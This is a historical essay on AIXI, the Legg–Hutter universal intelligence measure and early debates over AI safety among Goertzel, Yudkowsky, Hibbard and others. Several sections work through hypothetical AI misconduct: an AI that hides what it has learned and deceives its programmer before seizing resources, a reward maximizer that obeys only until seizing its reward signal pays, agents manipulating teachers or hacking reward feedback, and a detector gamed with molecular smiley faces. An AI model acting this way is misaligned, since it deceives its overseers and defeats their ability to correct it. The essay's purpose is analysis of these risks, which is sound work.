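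Goertzel knew that this search would require far too much computation, and he called Hutter's work more exciting in theory than in practice. One contributor thought the computation required was less prohibitive than it looked, and estimated that human-level AI was feasible on ordinary silicon chips. James Rogers, another member of the list, liked the work but thought its unstated assumptions made it subtly misleading. He said he was not at liberty to explain which ones.

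Goertzel also overstated Hutter's result, writing that AIXItl would "provably" be as intelligent as any program of the same length, apart from constant factors. Hutter's theorem covers only programs that can also be shown, by a short proof, never to overrate their own actions.

In 2003 Yudkowsky told the list that AIXI lacked more than efficiency. He claimed that there were physically possible problems that humans solve easily for the maximum reward but that AIXI could not solve even in principle, however much computing power it had. Goertzel replied that he didn't see this and didn't believe it.

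### Gödel statements

Yudkowsky promised a challenge that would be intuitively fair and would measure success strictly by reward, so that nobody could dismiss it as a disagreement about Friendliness. Shane Legg, who later defined universal intelligence with Hutter, guessed that the challenge might give the agent a series of mathematical statements, some of them like Gödel's, and reward it for each one it correctly judged true or false. But he suspected that this was too close to the views of Roger Penrose, the physicist who holds that human mathematical insight goes beyond anything a computer can do.

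Kurt Gödel had shown in 1931 how to construct, for a formal system such as that of *Principia Mathematica*, a statement that is true but that the system cannot prove, provided the system is consistent. Yudkowsky rejected the conclusion, sometimes drawn from this, that humans can see a truth that machines can't. Humans know only that the statement is true if the system is consistent, and the system can prove that too. People have no proof that the system is consistent. They believe it by induction, because nobody has found a contradiction so far, and AIXItl can also do induction.

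Yudkowsky then predicted that in Legg's test AIXItl would "far outperform" humans with the same limits on program length and time. After the first few theorems, it would probably work out something like the rules of *Principia Mathematica*. Once it lost reward for misjudging a Gödel statement, it would move to a more complicated method that gave the right answer. In the limit, it would reproduce the examiner's procedure for deciding what was true, provided that the procedure was within its length and time limits. People, by contrast, might start calling every such statement true and then misjudge one constructed about themselves.

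### A Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy

Yudkowsky's own challenge was a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player faces an exact copy of itself. Two players in separate rooms each choose, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. The rewards might be as follows:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3 each | Agent 0, copy 4 |
| **Agent defects** | Agent 4, copy 0 | 1 each |

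According to the usual analysis, the agent should defect, because defecting brings 4 instead of 3 if the copy cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the copy defects. But if both players follow this advice, each gets 1, when each could have had 3 by cooperating.

A person who knows that the other player is an exact copy can instead reason that both will reach the same decision, because they have the same mind and information. The only possible results are then 3 each or 1 each, and cooperating gives the better one. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had named this way of thinking "superrationality".

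Yudkowsky treated it as a special case of a rule he called the Golden Law. He saw a decision as the output of a mathematical pattern that may be at work in several places at once. An agent should therefore value an action by what would follow if every sufficiently similar decision process produced it. Under this rule, even an agent that cares only about its own reward will cooperate with the copy.

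The likeness needn't be perfect either. Let p be the probability that the other player makes the same choice as the agent, whichever choice that is. Cooperating is then worth 3p, and defecting is worth 1 × p + 4 × (1 − p) = 4 − 3p, so cooperating is better whenever p is above 2/3. At p = 0.9, for example, cooperating is worth 2.7 and defecting is worth 1.3.

Yudkowsky thought AIXI could not use such correlations in its decisions. Hutter's model places the copy in the environment, which the agent affects only by sending it actions. When the players choose at the same time in sealed rooms, neither choice can influence the other. An agent that treats the copy's move as already settled, even if unknown, will always gain by defecting, so two such agents both defect and get 1 each.

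Simulating its copy doesn't help AIXItl either, because the copy uses far more computing time than AIXItl allows any program it considers. *Can AIXI be trained to do anything a human can?* gives the same limit as a reason why AIXItl cannot recognize the computer running its code as itself. A person doesn't need to simulate the other player, because knowing that the other player is a copy is enough.

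A program that reasons like this person might well fit within AIXItl's limits. It would recommend cooperating and rate that action at 3. But AIXItl would need a proof that this rating isn't too high, and under the mixture ξ, cooperating is worth 3 only if nearly all the weight is on programs in which the copy cooperates when AIXItl does.

Such programs do exist, so the outcome is less certain than the argument for defection suggests. A very short program can take the agent's move as input and report the same move for the copy. Suppose the two players have met many times and have always defected. This history fits equally well with the hypothesis that the copy always defects and the hypothesis that it always matches the agent. If each has half the weight, cooperating in the next round is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and defecting is worth 1. AIXI would cooperate, and so would its copy, which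 has the same history and does the same calculation. The case for defection is stronger when the players meet only once, after long experience of a world in which other people's moves don't match the agent's. AIXItl would also need short proofs about the values involved.

The comparison with humans is also uneven, because a person plays against another person while AIXItl plays against another AIXItl. The challenge doesn't contradict Hutter's theorem about AIXItl, but it counts against his broader claim that AIXItl is superior to any other agent with the same limits.

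Dai, who was also on the list, questioned the standard of rationality behind the challenge. As far as he knew, game theorists did not generally accept superrationality as a valid principle of decision making, and he asked why advanced minds would use it. Yudkowsky answered by quoting Dai's own earlier definition of the value of a course of action as an average over possible states of the world, each weighted by its probability "if the course was chosen". If the agent's choice is evidence about the copy's choice, this definition favours cooperating. The remaining dispute was whether a rational agent should use such evidence when its choice has no causal effect on the other player. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014), which Yudkowsky co-wrote, later studied a related case in which programs can read each other's code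 before they play.

### AIXI as an "acid test"

Yudkowsky also wanted to use AIXI to settle arguments about safety. He complained that informal theories of AI were impossible to refute, because their defenders could always appeal to some feature the critic had left out. He had tried to persuade the computer scientist Bill Hibbard that reinforcement alone was not a complete solution to Friendliness. By Yudkowsky's account, Hibbard answered that Yudkowsky was forgetting about temporal credit assignment, the process of working out which earlier actions led to a later reward.

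Nobody can give that answer about AIXI, because its definition is complete and already takes account of every later reward up to its horizon. If someone believes that a training method would make AIXI safe, a critic can work out from the formula what AIXI would do. Yudkowsky called this an "acid test" of people's intuitions. He suggested that Goertzel take any mental ability he knew how to program and check whether he could see at once how it arises in AIXI, or why it doesn't. Yudkowsky also argued that if Goertzel couldn't see what was deadly in AIXI, he didn't know how to make Novamente safe.

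Yudkowsky asked whether Goertzel would count it as a "practice loss" if Yudkowsky could show that Goertzel's strategy for teaching morality would lead to human extinction when applied to AIXI, and Goertzel had not foreseen this. Goertzel could keep working on Novamente, but he would have to accept that he wasn't yet ready to build an AI more intelligent than people. Yudkowsky said that he had one practice loss himself and had changed his behaviour because of it.

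Goertzel didn't accept these terms. He had not thought hard about AIXI, he was typing quickly between other jobs, and he had a meeting about funding in half an hour. He wrote that what he noticed about AIXI in a few spare moments was a poor guide to what he and his colleagues would notice about Novamente, which they understood far better. Yudkowsky replied that being too busy to work something out doesn't make it less dangerous, and that Goertzel's tiredness was evidence that he wasn't ready.

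Goertzel was right, regardless of his schedule, that a failure in AIXI doesn't show that a different design will fail for the same reason. But the failure does refute the general claim that the right feedback makes any sufficiently intelligent learner good, so a designer who still expects training to work must now explain which feature of the design makes the difference.

### An AI that only seems to learn morality

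Goertzel broadly agreed with Yudkowsky's summary of his plan. The programmers would raise a young AI, give it the right feedback on moral questions, and learn about AI morality as they went. Yudkowsky feared that this could fail without warning, and told a story to show how.

A programmer believes that all morality rests on rational self-interest, and that AIs can improve only at a steady, linear rate. The programmer therefore builds a completely selfish AI, tells it that cooperation serves its interests, and punishes it whenever it doesn't cooperate. The young AI depends on its teacher for most of its information and can't resist punishment, so it cooperates. The programmer's theory predicts this, so the plan seems to be working.

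As the AI becomes more intelligent, it discovers two mistakes in the theory. The AI's growth isn't linear, and a superintelligence gains more by turning people into computing material than by trading with them. It also knows about deception, which the programmer had to describe in order to explain why agents cooperate. So it hides what it has learned and offers an attractive theory of how humans and AIs will grow rich together. Then it promises a greatly improved antibiotic if the programmer lets it experiment with making proteins. A year later, it has turned the whole solar system into computing material. Yudkowsky thought the real interval would be much shorter, and said a year only because Goertzel disagreed with him about how fast AIs would improve.

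The AI's goals never change in this story, but good behaviour stops being its best plan once it is strong. The same can happen to a reward maximizer. Suppose an agent has 1,000 steps left, and obeying its teachers brings an average reward of 0.9 per step, or 900 in total. If it seizes the reward signal, it will get 1 per step, or 1,000 in total, but if the attempt fails, it will get nothing. The expected reward from trying is 1,000 times the chance of success, so the agent obeys as long as that chance is below 90 percent. Its teachers see the same good conduct whether the chance is 1 percent or 89 percent.

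Goertzel agreed that AI morality was a deep problem and that a silent failure "clearly" could happen. But he had found nothing in Yudkowsky's writings that supported even a rough estimate of its probability, or that showed an AI had no real chance of turning out well by accident. Yudkowsky admitted that his published work didn't show this. He based the conclusion on an unwritten theory that human morality contains a "critical string" of information too long to arise by chance. The argument depends on the premise that no shorter or more common route leads to acceptable behaviour, and Goertzel had no way to examine that premise.

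Yudkowsky also conceded that nobody could formally prove how likely the silent failure was, because the likelihood depends on the mistakes people tend to make. He could only report that every human error about AI morality he had seen so far could lead to it. He asked Goertzel to treat him like a specialist in an unfamiliar field. If the conclusions Goertzel could check, such as the one about copies of AIXItl, turned out to be right, that would be some reason to trust the ones he couldn't.

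Goertzel doubted that anyone yet knew enough about AGI to build a systematic theory of its morality, and he expected to learn more mainly by experimenting with AGI systems. He noted that Legg had higher hopes for mathematics. Goertzel thought mathematical theory would become really useful only when it developed together with practical work. He allowed that experience might one day show that a systematic theory was necessary.

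Yudkowsky focused on this last concession. Goertzel was relying on experience to tell him whether he needed a theory, but in a silent failure nothing looks wrong until it is too late. This is a serious difficulty for a purely experimental approach, though it assumes that the AI makes no visible mistakes along the way. An AI that is clever enough to attempt deception but not yet good at it might be caught, which would give Goertzel the warning he was counting on. We can't work out how often that would happen from AIXI's definition, because AIXI calculates perfectly from the first step and lacks only information.

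### Hutter's answer in 2005

Hutter himself accepted in *Universal Artificial Intelligence* that a sufficiently intelligent agent rewarded by humans might increase its rewards by psychologically manipulating or threatening its teachers. He regarded this as a general social problem that successful AI would create, not one specific to AIXI, because any intelligence superior to ours would be able to manipulate us.

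The ability may be general, but the motive to use it depends on the agent's goals. An agent that maximizes rewards from a teacher can gain as much by deceiving or frightening the teacher as by satisfying them. An agent with goals about the state of the world, as Dai had proposed, might still deceive people to reach those goals, but it would gain nothing from the teacher's approval alone.

Hutter then considered an agent with no humans to manipulate, for example one whose rewards are linked to its survival. Such an agent "may directly hack into its reward feedback", he wrote. He thought AIXI would probably resist doing this, because hacking was unlikely to improve its long-term survival. Dai had used drugs to show how an agent cheats its evaluator, but Hutter noted that most people avoid hard drugs for a similar reason, knowing that the long-term consequences are catastrophic.

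Hutter's answer depends on what happens after the hack. Suppose that honest work earns an average of 0.6 per step for 1,000 steps, or 600 in total. An agent that hacks its reward gets 1 per step, but it neglects everything else and breaks down after 50 steps. If the agent counts all 1,000 steps, it refuses to hack, since 50 is much less than 600. If it counts only the next 50 steps, it hacks, since honest work would earn only 30 in that time. And if it can keep itself running for more than 600 steps after the hack, it should hack even with the long horizon. In AIXI's formula, survival has value only through the rewards it makes possible. Hutter's drug comparison therefore works best for an agent that can't look after itself after the hack, and a more capable agent has less reason to refuse.

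## Intelligence defined as expected reward across all computable environments, 2005 to 2008

Hutter's ordering of agents put AIXI at the top by definition, so AIXI's rank showed that it was intelligent only if the ordering measured intelligence. Shane Legg, Hutter's doctoral student at IDSIA, first asked what psychologists and AI researchers meant by "intelligence", then looked for a formula that expressed it.

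Legg and Hutter first published their measure of intelligence in a two-page conference paper, *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents* (2005). They gave the full argument in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), an article in *Minds and Machines*. Legg revised the argument and added replies to critics in his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008). He wrote in the thesis that the specific formulation of the measure was his own, although many of the thesis's ideas came from working with Hutter and others.

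The popular press covered the definition early. In a French magazine article, *Measuring the intelligence of a machine*, Fievet (2005) reported that Legg had found the response "very positive", apart from people who thought no formula could define intelligence. Blay Whitby, quoted in the same article, expected objections but called the test "a good start".

### One sentence from many definitions

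Legg and Hutter began with ten definitions by psychologists. Alfred Binet, who created the first modern intelligence test in 1905, stressed judgement and adapting to circumstances. Walter Bingham described intelligence as an organism's ability to solve new problems. Robert Sternberg described it as skill in achieving whatever a person wants from life within their own society, such as good grades or a career in basketball.

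All ten describe an individual dealing with something outside itself, which Legg and Hutter called the environment. The individual can succeed or fail, so there must be a goal. The emphasis on learning and adapting implies that the individual doesn't fully know the environment in advance. Legg and Hutter combined these features in one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." The 2005 version had "general ability" instead of "ability" but was otherwise the same.

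These ten definitions agree partly because Legg and Hutter chose ones in which they saw a similar perspective. They separately discussed others, including Lewis Terman's "ability to carry on abstract thinking", which they thought only moved the problem to defining abstract thinking. A statement signed by 52 experts listed reasoning, planning, learning from experience and other abilities. Legg and Hutter accepted the list but treated intelligence as the effect of such abilities, because a machine might succeed by using abilities that people lack.

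Herbert Woodrow's definition, "the capacity to acquire capacity", was harder for Legg and Hutter to fit into their own. It raises the question of whether a young child, who learns fast but knows little, is as intelligent as an adult. They answered that solving a hard problem immediately shows experience, and that someone who solves it eventually may only have been patient enough to keep trying possibilities until one worked. They concluded that intelligence is the ability to learn and adapt as quickly as the problem allows.

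### Turning the sentence into a formula

An agent needs a way to learn its goal. Building the goal into the agent would limit it to that one goal, and explaining the goal in words would exclude dogs, cats and most machines. Legg and Hutter therefore used rewards to convey the goal, as Hutter had done for AIXI. Similarly, a dog in training always works for treats, but the trainer decides which trick earns one.

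Legg and Hutter also had to decide how to compare early and late rewards. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn a reward of 0.9 at every step. Another spends 80 steps experimenting, at an average of 0.2, and then earns 1 at every step. After 100 steps the first agent has a total of about 90 and the second has 36. The second catches up at step 640 and stays ahead from then on, so which agent is better depends on how many steps are counted.

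Discounting later rewards at a fixed rate would solve the problem, but, as Hutter had noted, it would also impose a time scale. If each reward counts 0.95 times as much as the one before, the agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 steps ahead. Legg and Hutter wanted a single measure of intelligence, and each discount rate would give a different one.

Legg and Hutter removed the discount rate by admitting only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. One environment might offer 1/2 at the first step, 1/4 at the second and so on, while another might offer its whole reward at step 1,000. Each environment then has its own balance between early and late rewards, and the measure covers all of them. The bound also keeps totals finite. Without it, an agent that earned 0.1 at every step forever and one that earned 0.9 would both have infinite totals.

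To cover a "wide range", Legg and Hutter included every computable environment that meets this condition. There are infinitely many, so they can't all have the same weight, and Legg and Hutter gave simpler ones more. They argued that people who prefer simple explanations already score better on intelligence tests. Most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces the first four numbers, but it gives 58 next, which an examiner would mark wrong.

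An intelligent choice can still turn out badly. Legg and Hutter give the example of a man who lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or No?" about each. Saying yes wins the note, and saying no loses it. By the thirteenth note any sensible player says yes, but this time the man shoots anyone who does. A player too dull to have noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that favours the sensible player on average, even though that player does worse in this game.

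The resulting formula is

Υ(π) = Σ_{μ ∈ E} 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where

- Υ (upsilon) is the universal intelligence of the agent;
- π is the agent's policy, which may choose actions at random with fixed probabilities;
- μ is one environment, and E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1;
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of its shortest description on the reference machine;
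- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the policy can expect in that environment.

Each additional bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. The weights add up to at most 1, and the total reward in any environment is also at most 1, so every agent scores between 0 and 1.

Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 2, 4 and 5 bits. A specialist agent gets the full reward in the simplest and nothing in the others, while a generalist does fairly well in all three.

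| Complexity | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward | Specialist's contribution | Generalist's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 1/4 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.175 |
| 4 bits | 1/16 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.05625 |
| 5 bits | 1/32 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.028125 |
| Total | | | | 0.25 | about 0.259 |

The generalist wins narrowly. If its reward in the simplest environment fell from 0.7 to 0.65, its total would be about 0.247 and the specialist would win, despite failing completely in two of the three environments.

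An environment can be complex without being difficult. Legg and Hutter described an intricately structured environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. They weighted environments by complexity rather than difficulty because an agent's preference for simple explanations concerns how the world works, whether or not the details affect its reward.

### Why AIXI has the highest score

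A policy's universal intelligence is its expected total reward under the mixture ξ. AIXI maximizes this quantity, so no agent can score higher than AIXI.

Legg explained in his thesis that AIXI had to be adjusted to match the new measure. Hutter's AIXI uses a horizon or discounts later rewards, while the measure does neither, so one has to remove the discounting from AIXI and restrict it to environments with bounded total reward. Legg called this modified AIXI the most intelligent agent "by construction" and took its score as an upper limit for all future machines, however good their hardware or algorithms.

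Support for the measure depends on whether the steps from the experts' definitions to the formula are sound, and whether the formula ranks familiar agents sensibly. AIXI's top rank is not evidence for the measure, just as it was not for Hutter's earlier ordering.

### How the measure ranks other agents

Legg and Hutter rank an agent that acts at random lowest in intelligence, at least among agents that aren't trying to fail. It still collects some reward, because some environments give reward regardless of what the agent does.

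Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, also scores very low. It excels in one environment, chess, which has little weight because describing it takes many bits. If the description took 1,000 bits, perfect play would add only 2^(−1000) to the score.

A very basic learner ranks above both. It keeps a table of the average reward that followed each action after each observation. Nine times in ten it takes the action with the highest average for the current observation, and otherwise it acts at random. Unlike Deep Blue, it can exploit simple regularities in a great many environments.

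A longer memory and looking further ahead both raise the learner's score further. Suppose an environment gives a reward only when the agent's action differs from its previous one. The basic learner can't discover this, because its table doesn't record the previous action, but a learner with a longer memory can. Looking ahead helps in a game about a playground slide. At step k, resting at the bottom gives a reward of 2^(−k−4) and climbing gives nothing, but sliding down on the next step gives much more. Over the first two steps, resting earns 1/32 + 1/64 = 3/64, and climbing and sliding earns 0 + 1/4 = 16/64. A learner that looks two rewards ahead therefore climbs, while one that considers only the next reward rests, except when it climbs by chance.

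Legg and Hutter did not try to place humans on the scale. They expected people to do well in very simple environments, but much of the human brain specializes in processing information from the human senses. They thought that some machine learning algorithms might not be far behind people on this measure, and that only experiments could settle the question.

These rankings rest on informal comparisons, since nobody can calculate the scores. Legg also imagined a program that can learn to predict only two sequences, endless 0s and endless 1s. It outranks Deep Blue because those environments are so simple, though he admitted that "intuitively we would expect the reverse". He argued that such cases arise only with artificial specialists, since anyone who can play chess can also continue a row of 0s. He also concluded that AI research had gone backwards by this measure, because early researchers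 had worked on simple but general reasoning and later ones had built ever narrower systems.

### Objections that Legg and Hutter answered

According to Legg and Hutter, the most common objection was that the definition was obviously wrong, and the second most common was that it was obviously right and everyone already knew it. Nobody who made the first objection could explain it, including a critic whom one of them chased out of a conference centre and down the street to ask. They partly accepted the second, because the formula follows quite easily for anyone who already regards reinforcement learning as the right framework for AI. Many people don't regard it that way.

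Two philosophical objections apply to any test that considers only behaviour. Ned Block imagined a machine that converses convincingly by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, and argued that the answers involve no understanding. Legg and Hutter responded to Block's objection by saying that they didn't care how a machine achieved its score, because a table that succeeded in a huge range of environments would still be an amazing machine. They responded to Searle's by saying that the measure already counts understanding if it improves performance anywhere, and that understanding with no effect on performance has no bearing on their aim of building powerful and flexible machines. They treated consciousness and emotion the same way.

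Under this definition, a table like Block's can be almost as intelligent as AIXI. AIXI's total score is finite, so a finite number of possible histories must account for nearly all of it. A table that lists AIXI's action for each of those histories scores almost as high, whatever it does elsewhere, and enlarging the table can make the gap as small as one likes. No one could build a useful table of this kind, but the definition ranks it above every human and machine with a lower score.

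Legg and Hutter's measure gives simple environments more weight, so patterns tend to continue and an agent can gain by noticing them. This was their reply to the "no free lunch" theorems, published by David Wolpert and William Macready in 1997, which seem to rule out any general measure of intelligence. The theorems show that all search methods do equally well on average when all possible problems are weighted equally. Prediction has a similar limit. If every sequence of bits is equally likely, the next bit is 0 half the time whatever came before, so no predictor can do better than guessing.

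They allowed that some other theorem might limit the scores of computable agents. The table argument shows that no such limit lies below AIXI's score, but it doesn't cover agents of a reasonable size. In his thesis, Legg proved related limits on prediction. For any computable predictor, one can generate a sequence by running the predictor and always writing the opposite of its forecast. The predictor is then wrong at every step, although the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor itself. He also proved that a program able to learn every sequence up to a high level of complexity must itself be complex. Beyond some level of complexity, no fixed system of axioms can prove that a particular program has this ability. He wrote that these results end the hope of finding an extremely general but fairly simple prediction algorithm.

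Legg also answered the objection that an agent can't be intelligent unless it chooses its own goals. People choose careers, he said, but perhaps only to serve fixed biological drives, such as the drive for status. He acknowledged that this view was controversial and offered it only as one way chosen goals and fixed motives could coexist. Others complained that the measure clashed with the everyday use of the word "intelligence". Legg replied that someone who feels "full of energy" on a spring morning isn't using the physicist's concept of energy, but this doesn't make the physicist's concept wrong.

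### Is a reward enough to represent a goal?

The measure equates success with reward received, so it shares a limitation that Dai had pointed out in AIXI in 2002, which is that an agent may care about things that never affect its percepts. Such an agent could be very good at pursuing its own aims and still score low. Legg discussed a mild version of this problem, in which a child rushes through an IQ test to go outside and play. He argued that calling someone intelligent means that some reasonable test would reveal their intelligence, and that this child may need a bribe. Bribes work for people because an examiner can usually find something they want. They work less well for an agent that wants no reward the examiner can send, because the score depends on the policy the agent actually follows.

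Legg and Hutter also conceded that their framework would become meaningless if the agent controlled its own rewards, because a perfect agent could give itself the maximum. Like Dai, they compared this to taking drugs. They wrote that a more accurate model would have a separate goal system that observes the environment and sends rewards to the agent, but they treated this system as part of the environment to keep the definition simple. That is reasonable when an examiner controls the rewards, but it makes the definition little help in understanding an agent that could interfere with the examiner.

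### No charge for computation

Several researchers had included efficiency in their definitions of intelligence. Ray Kurzweil defined intelligence as the optimal use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals. Pei Wang defined it as adapting to the environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. By these definitions, AIXI is a poor model of intelligence because it needs unlimited computation.

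Legg and Hutter thought that adding resource limits to their definition of intelligence was either unnecessary or wrong. If limits are an unavoidable part of reality, every real agent already faces them. If someone found a vastly more powerful way to compute, it would be odd to call the resulting machines unintelligent. They also argued that a rat that learned and solved problems as well as a human would not be more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. They considered efficiency an important aim for AI research, but separate from intelligence.

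The rat example is persuasive, but the claim that limits are unnecessary doesn't fit their own formula. Agent and environment take turns, and the environment waits for each action, so an agent that needs a million years to choose a move scores the same as one that chooses the same move in a second. In the real world, the slow agent would lose the opportunity. Because the formula ignores speed, an engineer can't use it to choose between a fast design and a slightly better one that is too slow to use.

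### Hibbard's objection to the weights

Bill Hibbard, who had argued with Yudkowsky about reinforcement and Friendliness, objected in *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments* (2011) that the Legg–Hutter weights give more credit for success in easy environments than in difficult ones. He proposed using a series of increasingly difficult sets of environments and measuring an agent's intelligence by the most difficult set it can pass.

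The weights can make a small improvement in a simple environment count more than a large one in a complex environment. Improving by one percentage point in a 2-bit environment adds 0.0025 to an agent's score, while going from total failure to complete success in a single 20-bit environment adds about 0.000001. The first improvement counts more than 2,600 times as much, although most people would find the second more impressive.

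One reply is that low complexity doesn't always make an environment easy. A short program can multiply two large primes and reward the agent for finding them, which may be extremely hard. Also, Legg and Hutter gave simple environments more weight because an agent that knows nothing about its surroundings should expect them to be simple. Their score measures how well an agent can expect to do under that assumption, while Hibbard's measures the hardest level it can reach. Hibbard's version is closer to how people talk about exceptional ability, but someone has to choose the sets of environments and the pass marks.

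### Chollet's objection: skill is not intelligence

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, made a more basic objection in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that a developer can produce almost any level of skill at a given task by supplying enough built-in knowledge or training data, so high skill may be little evidence that a system can handle something new. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill across a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how far the tasks differ from what it has already encountered.

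If two programs start with the same knowledge and reach expert level at a new game, one after 20 rounds and the other after 20 million, Chollet would call the first more intelligent. The Legg–Hutter measure can also rank the first higher, because rewards lost while learning lower the total. Legg and Hutter made this point when they described a fast learner as "data efficient".

The two definitions treat built-in knowledge differently. Suppose a programmer gives an agent a perfect solution to each of the three example environments, and the first observation shows which environment the agent is in. The agent gets the full reward in all three and scores 0.25 + 0.0625 + 0.03125, or about 0.344. It beats the generalist without learning any skill. For Chollet, this success reflects the programmer's intelligence.

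Stored solutions to a limited number of environments could still bring a high score, because the simplest environments carry most of the weight in the formula. This holds even if, as a defender of the formula might reply, no programmer could store solutions for infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter had accepted this consequence when they said they didn't care whether a machine used a table. Their definition suits someone who wants to know what a finished machine can achieve, while Chollet's is better for judging how well it would cope with a task its makers had not prepared it for.

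### From Legg's thesis to the definitions of 2025 and 2026

Legg ended his thesis by discussing the consequences of building highly intelligent machines. A machine with a very high score could, by definition, achieve a vast range of goals, and he wrote that it would have nearly absolute power. He thought it might bring great prosperity or disaster, and urged people to prepare before such machines seemed near. He called the Singularity Institute perhaps the leading organization working on the problem, and noted that its recommended core reading included work by Hutter.

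Legg founded the AI company DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman in 2010 and later became its chief AGI scientist. Google bought the company in 2014. *Levels of AGI* (2023), which Legg wrote with Meredith Ringel Morris and other colleagues, takes a more practical approach to general intelligence. It rates systems by the breadth of tasks they can perform and by how well they perform them compared with skilled adults. Like the 2007 article, it emphasizes breadth and what a system can do, regardless of how the system works internally, but it drops the sum of rewards and the weighting by simplicity.

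Other prominent definitions in use by 2025 also measure AI against people. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks and many co-authors defined it as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took ten areas of ability from a psychological theory of human intelligence and weighted them equally in the total score.

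The reward formula is still used mainly in the mathematical study of universal agents. Hutter, David Quarel and Elliot Catt included it in a 2024 textbook, and others have adapted the idea to agents that are physically part of their environment.

Tests designed for people are much easier to apply than a sum over infinitely many environments, but they assume that the test-taker isn't just a collection of programs written for the usual questions. Legg and Hutter discussed a proposal to judge machines by such tests in 2007. They pointed out that the assumption is safe for a person, but that a computer running such programs could get a respectable IQ score and be nearly useless at anything else.

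## How the Singularity Institute reasoned with AIXI, 2006 to 2016

Researchers at the Singularity Institute cared most about what an agent's rewards were for, but its Legg–Hutter score depends only on how much reward it collects. They thought an extremely capable AI could still do terrible things, and AIXI gave them an exact example to reason about. But Yudkowsky had reached this conclusion before he studied AIXI, and he did not use AIXI in his next long argument about reinforcement.

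### Yudkowsky and Hibbard on reinforcement

In 2006 Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter on AI and existential risk. He quoted a 2001 proposal by Bill Hibbard as an example of a failed idea. Hibbard wanted machines to learn to recognize happiness in human faces, voices and body language. Designers would then hard-wire the result into a superintelligent machine, which would receive a reward when people were happy. Yudkowsky objected that the machine might earn the same reward by making tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard answered that a superintelligence would not be fooled by something any person can see through.

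Yudkowsky replied on 12 June 2006 that Hibbard was confusing the ability to discriminate between pictures with the ability to classify them. A computer can notice that two pictures differ by comparing them dot by dot, but classifying them means sorting them into the categories someone had in mind, and the pictures don't contain that information. He mentioned a possibly apocryphal story about an army neural network that was supposed to detect camouflaged tanks but learned to detect cloudy days. Both rules fitted the photographs, so even a vastly larger network would have made the same mistake.

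In his second example, a young AI learns from three human smiles labelled "plus" and twelve pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car labelled "minus". It grows into a superintelligence and meets 18 new items, including two human smiles and three molecular smiley faces. A rule that labels only the two human smiles "plus" and a rule that labels all five "plus" both fit every training example. There are 2^18, or 262,144, ways to label the new items, and the training labels alone exclude none of them. The AI needs some prior preference among rules, and designers who don't understand that preference can't tell which rule it has learned.

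Hibbard answered three days later. He wrote that reinforcement learning is a problem that many algorithms can solve, and he counted evolution as an example because survival and reproduction reinforce useful mutations. He therefore thought it unfair to judge his idea by a primitive neural network. He also thought Yudkowsky's scenario contradicted itself, since it required a machine clever enough to rule the world but too stupid to distinguish a smiley face from a person. He argued that people agree well enough about what counts as human to understand one another, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to share this consensus if it were rewarded for classifications that agreed with theirs.

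Hibbard had given up hard-wiring by 2004. His newer scheme used one layer of reward to teach the machine a definition of happiness that people agreed with, and a second to reward it for making people happy by that definition. He also wanted the machine to rate a dead person as maximally unhappy, so that it would gain nothing by killing unhappy people, and to average happiness over the population, so that it would have no reason to change the number of people. Yudkowsky thought these repairs missed the point, because the machine might now fill the world with molecular speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" to satisfy its learned idea of agreement.

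Hibbard's charge of contradiction fails if we separate what a machine knows from what it is rewarded for. A superintelligence could know exactly what its teachers meant by happiness and still be built to maximize the output of a detector that responds to smiley faces. Hibbard's later scheme is harder to dismiss, because the machine keeps correcting its idea of happiness as it learns more about people. Yudkowsky showed that this learning could go wrong in situations very unlike the training examples, but not that it usually would, and his 15 examples are far fewer than any real system would receive.

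Neither man mentioned AIXI in these messages, though it would have helped Yudkowsky answer Hibbard's complaint that he was blaming reinforcement learning for the faults of one weak algorithm. AIXI is an ideal solver of the reinforcement learning problem. Suppose its reward comes from a fixed detector that outputs 1 for both a human smile and a molecular smiley face. AIXI would learn to predict the detector perfectly, including its mistakes, and then make whichever pattern was easier to produce. It wouldn't need to tamper with anything, since the detector would be working as built.

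### Two prizes and a talk

Despite the quarrel, the institute honoured Hibbard's later work. It had offered $1,000 for the best paper on safe designs or goals for AGI at a 2012 conference in Oxford. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) announced that Hibbard had won with *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*. Hobson (2012) interviewed him for Hibbard's university in *Bill Hibbard Awarded Turing Prize*, where Hibbard compared his work to the study of climate change. He said that he belonged to a community that studied the dangers of AI and was not trying to create it himself, which he expected a large organization to do.

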